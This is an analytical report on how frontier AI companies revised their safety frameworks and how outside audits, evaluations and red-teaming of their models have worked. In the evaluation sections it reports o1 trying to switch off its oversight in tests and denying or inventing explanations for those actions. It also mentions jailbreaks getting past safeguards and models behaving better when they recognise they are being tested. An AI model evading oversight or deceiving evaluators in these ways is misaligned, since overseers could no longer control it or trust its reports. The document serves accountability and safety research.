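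## Notice when a framework is changed

Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months. If it still hasn't run the tests on the last day of the third month, it can change the interval to six months without breaking its promise, because the old deadline hasn't passed. Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, since in 2023 nobody knew which tests and safeguards would work. But that freedom also lets a company rewrite a rule it is about to break, which leaves no violation for anyone to catch.

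Under a good revision procedure, someone other than the managers who want a change has to approve it, and the company tells the public about a new rule while there is still time to object. The company also keeps a record of old versions so readers can compare the wording, and publishes its reasons so they can judge whether the change was justified. A company can do some of these things without the others. Its board might approve a change that nobody outside hears about, or the company might post a new text without mentioning what it removed.

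### The procedures in the first three frameworks

Anthropic had the most demanding procedure for changing its framework. Under RSP 1.0, its board had to approve every update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board could approve an update that the Trust opposed, but the Trust's power to elect some directors gave the board a reason to listen.

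Anthropic also promised to note updates in the public document "before they are implemented". It set no minimum notice period, so a few minutes would have been enough. It did not promise to explain ordinary updates or to keep old versions online.

Anthropic did promise to explain a change to its restrictions in one situation. If a global catastrophe were imminent, for example because a rogue state was developing AI recklessly, and AI could help defend against it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would present its case to the public as far as possible.

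At OpenAI, staff who wanted to change the Beta framework had to send a written case to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal risk panel. The group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. This procedure would leave a written record inside the company, but OpenAI did not promise to tell the public about a change before or after making it.

Google DeepMind said in FSF 1.0 that it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". It could decide that a revision was not substantive, or that publishing it was not appropriate, and outsiders would not know there was a decision to dispute.

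All three companies later pledged in Seoul to publicly explain changes to their frameworks, and California law now requires something similar. In October 2024, Anthropic strengthened its procedure by promising to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog.

### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy was the first major revision of any of the three frameworks. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and said that its core commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards had not changed. The table compares some of the main promises in the two versions.

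| Subject | RSP 1.0 | RSP 2.0 | Named in the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular testing | Every three months | After six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques | Yes |
| Early signs of self-replication | Require ASL-3 safeguards | Require more tests and faster preparation | Yes |
| Evidence that a model is safe enough | Tests with pass marks | A written case, supported by tests | Yes |
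| Margin between test and danger | Sixfold, in effective compute | Informal forecasts | Yes |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed list | Broad outcomes | Yes, but not item by item |
| Loosening the rules because of others' actions | In an extreme emergency | If a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | No |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to support one | Run exercises and warn internal stakeholders | No |
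| Defining tests for ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model | Before deploying one | No |

Anthropic explained most of the changes it listed. It changed the testing interval because it had found that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This reason is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed in the announcement that it had finished one round of tests late, rather than using the new interval to hide the delay.

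The explanation for self-replication is less detailed. Anthropic wrote that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards, but it gave no evidence for this conclusion. Some critics complained that Anthropic had not explained the change at all. The announcement mentions neither the downgrade nor the longer interval between tests, so people who read only the announcement would not have known about either. Critics also disliked the loss of fixed pass marks, because the decision to apply stronger safeguards now depended more on the judgment of Anthropic's staff and chief executive.

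The most important change missing from the changelog was in a footnote about competitors. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models made it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, warning that this could lead to a "race to the bottom". In version 2.0, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. GovAI later pointed out that this was much broader than the original emergency clause.

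Suppose a competitor released a poorly protected model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to argue that this was an extreme emergency before loosening its own rules. Under version 2.0, it would have had to show only that the competitor's actions posed a serious risk and that its own models would add little to it. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate, but it no longer promised to consult governments first or make its case to the public. The version 2.0 exception was in a footnote to the clause on policy changes, so Anthropic would presumably still have needed its board's approval and a public update to use it.

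Removing the promise about finances also mattered, because a company that has planned its spending around steady new releases may be unable to afford a pause, even if it sincerely promised one. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had made "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments, but it did not include this removal among its examples.

Other promises were removed with only a general description of the change. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to exchange information with other AI developers about red-teaming results and national security threats once it had ASL-3 models. Version 2.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic wrote in the changelog only that it had made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

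Anthropic described its changelog as a list of "the most notable changes", which is reasonable for a long rewrite. But in the same document it promised to record any differences from the previous draft, and the changelog was incomplete by that standard. To find out what Anthropic had dropped, readers had to compare the two versions, which were both public.

Even a careful comparison of published versions could not show every change in practice. Anthropic admitted that in the first year it had used different evaluations from the placeholders in version 1.0 of its policy, and that it had been unclear about how and where to note such changes. It considered the replacements more accurate, but someone who read the policy that year could have mistaken the listed evaluations for the ones in use.

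### Later versions

The companies revised their frameworks more often from 2025 onwards. The table covers the first two versions from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic's versions up to July 2026.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version |
| December 18, 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | First version |
| May 17, 2024 | FSF 1.0 | First version |
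| October 15, 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Replaced pass marks with a written case |
| February 4, 2025 | FSF 2.0 | Recommended security levels and required a safety case for some releases |
| March 31, 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Added thresholds and dropped the promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| April 15, 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Ended the scorecard and removed persuasion |
| May 14, 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Narrowed ASL-3 protection against insiders |
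| February 24, 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Dropped the commitment to pause and added Risk Reports |
| April 2, 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Revised the threshold for automated research |
| April 29, 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| May 26, 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| July 8, 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Revised the automated-research threshold again and required disclosure of redactions |

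Google DeepMind explained the second version of its framework in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The framework now recommended a security level for each of its critical capability levels. It also required a safety case before the general release of a model with a critical capability that people could misuse. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. In the announcement, DeepMind lists what it added and why, but does not say whether it dropped or weakened any earlier promise.

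Google DeepMind presented the security levels as the minimum the whole field should apply. It argued that security was a collective-action problem, since one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them too. Anthropic used a similar argument a year later to explain why it was withdrawing some of its commitments.

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework the day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. The new version dropped the persuasion category, which could have blocked their release. OpenAI's recent models had reached only medium on persuasion, so the change probably did not affect the launch, but readers could not confirm this without a new rating.

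Anthropic's next revision, in March 2025, dropped a commitment shortly before its deadline. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next level required. The revision replaced this with a commitment to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that had reached that threshold. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

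*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic still had not publicly defined ASL-4. Whether this would have broken the 2023 promise depends on what "define" meant. By March 2025, Anthropic had described two abilities that it expected to require ASL-4 protections: substantially helping a state's weapons program, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. But it had not specified the protections for the weapons threshold, saying only that it planned to do so in a later update. A footnote in version 1.0 supports the article's complaint by explaining that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures.

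Still, "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic stated in the changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". But it put this under the heading "Iterative Commitment" and introduced the whole update as a clarification. Because the promise had lapsed in March, critics in May could accuse Anthropic of abandoning it but not of breaking it.

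### A change on the eve of a launch

The hardest case for a revision procedure is a company that loosens a rule just before it would apply, but openly and with reasons. Anthropic came close to this on May 14, 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the company's first deployment under the ASL-3 standards.

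The previous standard covered most threats from employees and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence agency. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access alone, as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no unusual skill who used those systems every day and decided to sell the weights would therefore fall outside the new standard.

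The main list of people the standard was supposed to stop still included "internal employees", and the exclusion was in a footnote. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It did not say how many employees had or could request this kind of access, so readers could not judge how minor the change was.

Anthropic gave two reasons. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's protections, than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing a model. For automated research, it was more worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside than about stolen weights.

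The argument about weapons has a weakness. A single employee who stole the weights could post them online, which would give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. A theft is less likely when few people could commit it, but it would do just as much harm. Anthropic may have been right that the remaining risk was small, but it gave no estimate.

On the public record, Anthropic appears to have followed its procedure. It published the new text, named the change in the changelog and gave its reasons. This notice was valuable because critics, who were already objecting the day after the launch, could compare the two wordings and argue about the reasoning. If Anthropic had applied the looser standard without changing the text, critics would have believed the old one was still in force.

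But readers still did not know whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. If it would have, the change made no difference to the launch and the timing may have been a coincidence. If not, Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it. Anthropic's published reasons are consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes applying the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as proactive, because the company was not sure the model needed it. This makes the change look less urgent, but Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections whenever it could not rule out the need for them. The wording of the standard therefore mattered even if Anthropic applied it as a precaution.

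Whenever a company loosens a rule, it could settle such questions by saying whether it currently meets the old one. A minimum notice period would also help. If looser rules took effect only after 30 days, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard on May 22 or wait until mid-June to launch. Stricter rules could still take effect immediately.

Anthropic has since moved slightly in the other direction. Version 2.2 required it to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but version 3.4 lets it publish a new version "prior to or on" the effective date. The practical difference is small, since the old rule already allowed publication the evening before, but Anthropic did not mention the change in its changelog.

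### Dropping the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains the original commitment to pause training if a model was about to need stronger security than Anthropic had in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic had expected to need security that could stop state-backed thieves once its models became dangerous enough, but it now only recommends that level of security for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

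It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals against which it grades its own progress.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the protections it expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a study by the research organization RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

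In the policy, Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the commitment in advance, which is better than waiting until a pause was due.

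Another argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI describes this as one of the justifications for the rewrite, and refers readers to a longer account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. If the incentive was strong enough, the commitment may have made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. But any rule with costly consequences has this problem, and letting an independent party decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would reduce it without removing the rule.

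GovAI's analysts at first viewed the update rather negatively because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought a real pause could have been a credible warning that pushed others to act. Anthropic's uncertainty about its test results weakens this last argument somewhat, since a pause might not persuade anyone if the company could not show that its model was dangerous.

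They became more positive after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the footnote about competitors to avoid it, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow in practice.

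Honesty is a good reason for a company to withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep, but withdrawing the promise does not give back what people lost by relying on it. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing is expensive, and people who trusted Anthropic in 2023 may have expected its commitment to hold then. Karnofsky has described the old commitments as "implied", but in 2023 Anthropic explicitly wrote "We commit to pause training". However, anyone who read the footnote in version 2.0 could have known that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if its competitors did not match them.

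GovAI also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability level. Outsiders might have found these easier to check than the pause commitment, because they do not depend on an uncertain judgment about what a model can do.

Anthropic gave uneven notice of the changes in version 3.0. It published a long and fairly candid post about why its earlier strategy had not worked as hoped, but the post does not contain the word "pause". The changelog entry is only two sentences long, one of which links to the post. GovAI's comparison shows that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy.

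Anthropic explained some later changes much better. Version 3.4 of its framework clarifies when Anthropic's models would count as having automated AI research, a threshold that affects when the company must seek outside review. One way to cross it is for AI to make progress twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly to the work.

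For example, suppose researchers once made two units of progress a year without AI. Ideas then become harder to find, so without AI they would now make only half a unit, but AI tools bring them back up to two. AI has quadrupled their speed, but this does not cross the threshold, because they are no faster than before. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it wanted to detect AI progress that was accelerating dramatically, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Readers may disagree with that choice, but they can see what it was and what it excludes.

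Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in some cases, depending on what its competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when either commitment applies, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' unreleased models.

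Unless one of those commitments applied, Anthropic's policy did not require the pause in general releases that the company began in late November 2026. The policy also sets no conditions for ending the pause, so Anthropic could resume releases at any time without changing its framework.

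## Outside audits, outside evaluations and outside red-teaming

Most of what the public knows about whether the companies followed their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. The usual remedy is to bring in independent outsiders, who can do three different jobs. Red-teamers look for faults in a model, evaluators measure what it can do, and auditors check whether what the company says about itself is true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all let outsiders test their models, but it is much less clear that anyone independent has checked whether they followed their frameworks.

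### What each kind of check can establish

In external red-teaming, experts probe a model in whatever way they like. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, estimated that each expert typically spends about ten hours doing this. Any fault they find is real, but if they find none, they may not have looked in the right place.

OpenAI's (2024) system card for the reasoning model o1 describes a typical exercise, in which red-teamers chatted with o1 and GPT-4o side by side without knowing which was which. In conversations where at least one model gave an unsafe answer, they rated o1 the safer of the two about 60% of the time. They also found that when o1 answered a dangerous request, it tended to give more detail. OpenAI could use these findings to improve the model, but they do not show how close o1 was to any capability threshold.

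In an external evaluation, a specialist team runs tests it has prepared in advance on a model and gets a score it can compare with those of other models. The team may have spent around 10,000 hours on the tests, by Stein-Perlman's estimate. The score measures what the model did with that team's tools in the time available, so the model's real ability may be higher.

Auditors examine the company, checking whether it reported its scores correctly (a results audit) or did what its framework required (a compliance audit).

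A company's framework might require it to test every model's hacking skills before release. A red-teamer might get the model to write malware, and an evaluator might find that it solves 30% of a set of hacking problems. An auditor with access to the company's records might discover that staff ran the required test two days after the release. Only the auditor has found a breach of the framework, and she could have done so without using the model.

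A clean compliance audit does not show that a release is safe, because a company can follow every line of a weak framework and still release something dangerous.

### The audit OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the firmest promise in the first three frameworks. It wrote in the Beta that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its scorecard evaluations and the matching safeguards to make sure it reported results accurately.

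OpenAI's framework let the company control the timing of audits. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appointed, would decide how often audits took place, and the leaders or the board could request extra ones. The framework set no minimum frequency. The leaders also had the final say on decisions about audits, unless the board overruled them.

Auditors could either reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methods, which offer very different levels of assurance. An auditor reproducing GPT-4o's score of 19% on high-school hacking problems would have to rerun the test, and would notice if the true figure was 29%. An auditor who only reviewed the method could agree that the test was well designed but miss an error in copying down the score.

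Even a full reproduction would have covered only part of the framework, because the clause applied to evaluations and safeguards. It did not require auditors to check whether OpenAI had tested after every doubling of effective compute, or whether the monthly reports had reached the board.

OpenAI included two hypothetical scenarios that show when an audit might matter most. In one, the persuasion example described earlier, a third-party audit confirms that the safeguards work before OpenAI approves the release. In the other, an audit comes before OpenAI develops a model that would be critical in cybersecurity. Both scenarios add in brackets "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI did not say what would happen if it could not find any. On a cautious reading, the model would have to wait, but the wording also allows OpenAI to go ahead without the audit.

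The Beta was in force for almost 16 months, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an audit under this clause. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch that he knew of no lab using audits to prevent extreme risks, apart from ordinary security and compliance audits and tests of the models themselves. The lack of a published audit does not prove a breach, because OpenAI promised to show audit records only to its board and staff, and outsiders never learned what schedule the advisory group had set, if any. Outsiders therefore could not check this promise, which was the most ambitious promise of outside scrutiny in the first three frameworks.

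### Anthropic's annual compliance review

Anthropic and DeepMind promised much less at first. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its early thoughts about ASL-4. DeepMind said it would "explore" how to involve third parties in assessing and reducing risks, which did not commit it to involving them. Neither proposed having outsiders check whether it was following its framework.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to section 7.2 of RSP 2.0 to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This is a compliance audit, and Anthropic noted that nobody had done one for a policy of this kind before.

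The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Suppose Anthropic wrote a Capability Report concluding that a model was safely below the threshold for biological weapons. The reviewer could check whether the report existed, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it, and whether the board had received it before the release. If so, Anthropic would pass, even if the report's conclusion was wrong.

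Some requirements fall between the two. RSP 2.0 kept the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute requires full testing. A reviewer could easily confirm that someone had calculated the rise. Whether the calculation was correct looks more like a substantive question, yet a mistake could lead Anthropic to skip a whole round of tests. The policy does not include the exact list of commitments under review, which Anthropic said it expected to revise.

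In the same section, Anthropic says it "will" seek input from outside experts while developing and conducting its assessments, but only that it "may" do so before making a final decision. An expert could therefore help design a biology test without seeing the results until after the model was released.

Counting from the date of the policy, the first annual review was due around October 2025 and the second around October 2026. Neither appears to be public. Anthropic may still have kept its commitment, because it promised to commission the reviews but did not promise to publish them. Version 3.4 of the policy keeps the annual review, still without a promise to publish. A one-page statement naming the reviewer, the period and the commitments covered would let outsiders confirm that a review had taken place and reveal almost nothing a competitor could use.

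### Who could test models before release

Outside testing has a longer public record than auditing. Stein-Perlman wrote in his May 2024 survey that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. He was correcting a common belief that METR regularly tested the leading companies' models before release.

AI Lab Watch lists only one recent example of a company giving an outside evaluator early access. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including the UK AI Safety Institute. The versions they received had safety training, and the 1.0 Ultra version also had safety filters. The groups could not fine-tune either model. DeepMind published high-level results from the tests of 1.5 Pro.

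All three companies had used external red-teamers, as their White House pledge required, but they could keep the pledge without letting outside teams run prepared tests of dangerous capabilities.

The depth of access matters because a model has far more users than testers. If one prompt in a thousand gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 200 prompts has only about an 18% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A million users who try one prompt each will find about a thousand. It is therefore little reassurance when a tester with the same access as users finds nothing. If the tester has a version that never refuses and still can't get dangerous help from it, users probably can't either. Someone who steals a model's weights can also retrain it, so testers would need to be able to retrain it too in order to judge the danger from theft.

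### The tests of late 2024

Outside testing expanded that autumn. The UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, and o1 before OpenAI released it on December 5. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and METR also tested o1. Anthropic said METR had also independently assessed the upgraded Sonnet.

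| Testers and model | Access | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A "limited period" before release | Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the US tests |
| US and UK institutes, o1 | A "limited period", with an early version that lacked some safeguards | Solved 45% of 40 hacking problems within ten tries; the best comparison model solved 35% |
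| Apollo Research, o1 | No access to the model's hidden reasoning | Tried to switch off its oversight in 5% of tests designed to tempt it |
| METR, o1 | An earlier version, without details of its training | Performed about as well as people given two hours per task |

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after the model's release, although Anthropic had seen the findings beforehand. The results were mostly close to those for earlier models. In the US hacking test, for example, the new Sonnet solved 13 of 40 problems (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

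The biology results show how much a score can depend on the testers' effort. Without added tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on most of the US institute's research questions. With access to bioinformatics software, the model sometimes did better than the experts. A company that tested the model only without tools could have misled readers even if it reported the lower score truthfully.

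The institutes were careful not to approve either model. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was safe or appropriate for release. They tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to work around these problems, but thought a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests. They also expected users, who would have more time, to find ways to improve the model's performance.

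Apollo had limited access when it tested whether o1 would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that its developers or users did not share. It told the model to pursue a goal, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Apollo could not see the model's private reasoning, which might have shown whether it was being deceptive, and had to rely on short summaries that it asked o1 to provide. When Apollo questioned o1 about its misaligned actions, the model denied them or made up an explanation in 99% of cases.

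Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, because it seemed too weak at acting on its own. But Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that risk directly.

METR's difficulties were more practical. It tested o1 as an agent, using scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had learned in training. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model used a tool incorrectly, so it did not regard its result as a good upper limit on what o1 could do.

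### What METR's result could not settle

METR's finding is in tension with OpenAI's rating of o1 as low for model autonomy. In the Beta framework, a model rated low can take "discrete actions if explicitly instructed", which OpenAI explained as limiting it to single-step tasks. METR had tested an earlier version of o1 on a range of multi-step tasks, and it performed about as well as people given two hours for each.

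OpenAI could defend the rating. A model reaches medium if it can "robustly" complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or if it can do well-specified coding tasks with "basic" scaffolding. METR got its best result with scaffolding it had adapted to o1, which included choosing among six options at each step. With a simpler setup, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market.

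Perhaps o1 fell between the two definitions. Outside evaluators can raise this question but cannot answer it, because the answer depends on what OpenAI's own tests showed and how the Safety Advisory Group interpreted them. An auditor could have looked at both. The choice between low and medium did not affect o1's release, but the same problem could arise between medium and high.

### Whether testers could publish

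The two institutes published their own reports, which are far more detailed than the companies' cards. The technical report by US AISI (2024) on the upgraded Sonnet even includes the instructions for the automated grader used in the safeguards tests. However, the UK institute did not publish the results of its biology tests on that model.

OpenAI summarized the work of Apollo and METR in the o1 card and referred readers to their full reports. OpenAI says it supports outside assessors in publishing more detailed work. But METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that previous arrangements with companies had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval.

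A reassuring evaluation is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked the report. An alarming one is still strong evidence, because the company had good reason to block it. Apollo's account of o1's deceptions is therefore more informative than a reassuring report on the same terms would have been.

Access improved in at least one respect the following year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and final release candidates. METR had tested only an earlier version of o1, so its findings might not have applied to the released model.

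### Leaks, cost and a shortage of auditors

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. An outsider with an unreleased model might leak its abilities, its launch date or embarrassing examples of its behaviour, any of which could help competitors. But companies already take this risk with red-teamers. OpenAI gave them versions of o1 from October to early December 2024. A small team of professional evaluators bound by a confidentiality agreement seems no more likely to leak, so the risk is a better reason to choose testers carefully than to have none.

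The staff time required is a stronger objection. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. Stein-Perlman replied in AI Lab Watch that Anthropic had never explained why. He accepted that deep access might be hard to arrange, but did not see why it would be hard to share the model through the ordinary developer interface, along with a version without safety training.

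METR's experience with o1 gives both sides some support. METR had access to the model but still struggled because it lacked information that OpenAI's engineers could have provided. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, and an agent takes much more work to set up. So access alone may not be enough, and Anthropic was probably right that good outside testing takes up its engineers' time. But a company that withholds this help can't treat the low scores as reassuring. Documenting the tool formats would also take little extra work, since the company needs the documentation anyway.

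The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem. OpenAI anticipated it in 2023 with its condition in brackets, and in 2026 Anthropic still wrote that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports. In reply, GovAI argued that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. Few people will found an auditing firm if its only possible clients might never hire it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, is trying to develop standards for audits of frontier developers.

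The shortage also does less to excuse the lack of a compliance audit than the lack of a technical one. An auditor doesn't need to understand neural networks to check whether a report reached the board before a release date. Accountants and lawyers do similar work in other industries. They would need a specialist's help with questions such as effective compute, but they could confirm most of the procedural steps in RSP 2.0 without it.

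### External review under Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic now has the most detailed rules for outside review, in section 3.6 of its policy. The policy requires a full review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Constantin reported that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report. thezvi wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least ask for one next time.

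Reviewers must know how tests can mislead, including when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and rules out teams whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Whether a team is that dependent will be hard to judge, because specialist reviewers need access to unreleased models and only a few companies can provide it.

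Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have about 30 days to comment publicly. Because the review comes this late, their comments can embarrass Anthropic after a bad decision but are unlikely to prevent one. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may eventually require this.

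Reviewers have to say whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with its main claims and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They are not asked whether Anthropic followed the rest of its policy. The annual compliance review covers that, but the policy does not require anyone to publish the review.

### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, although the policy did not require it. The first was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review changed as the two organizations exchanged comments. This probably improved the report, but it also means readers saw a version Anthropic had already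 corrected.

METR then began publishing reviews of both the versions of Anthropic's reports it first received and the revised versions. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about the tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

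METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A reviewer who had to answer before the launch might have reached a less reassuring conclusion.

The most revealing review examined Anthropic's claim, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

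METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic reached that result. Five of the 16 respondents had not initially chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It still worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

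One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The correct count was 15 participants who thought the model probably did not meet the threshold and one who did not answer.

Even 16 clear answers would have proved little, because the lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%. It also objected to the survey's wording, which included a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

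METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey and dropped its objection to it from the updated review.

Here an outsider did part of what OpenAI had promised in 2023. METR checked a reported result against the evidence behind it and found a mistake. Readers of the public report could not have caught the mistake because they didn't have the employee's response, which METR learned of only because Anthropic disclosed it during their correspondence.

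METR began the review on March 6, sent its first list of disagreements on March 25 and published on May 8. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it and redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review entirely.

### One assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw reasoning, which Apollo had not been able to see in o1. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI.

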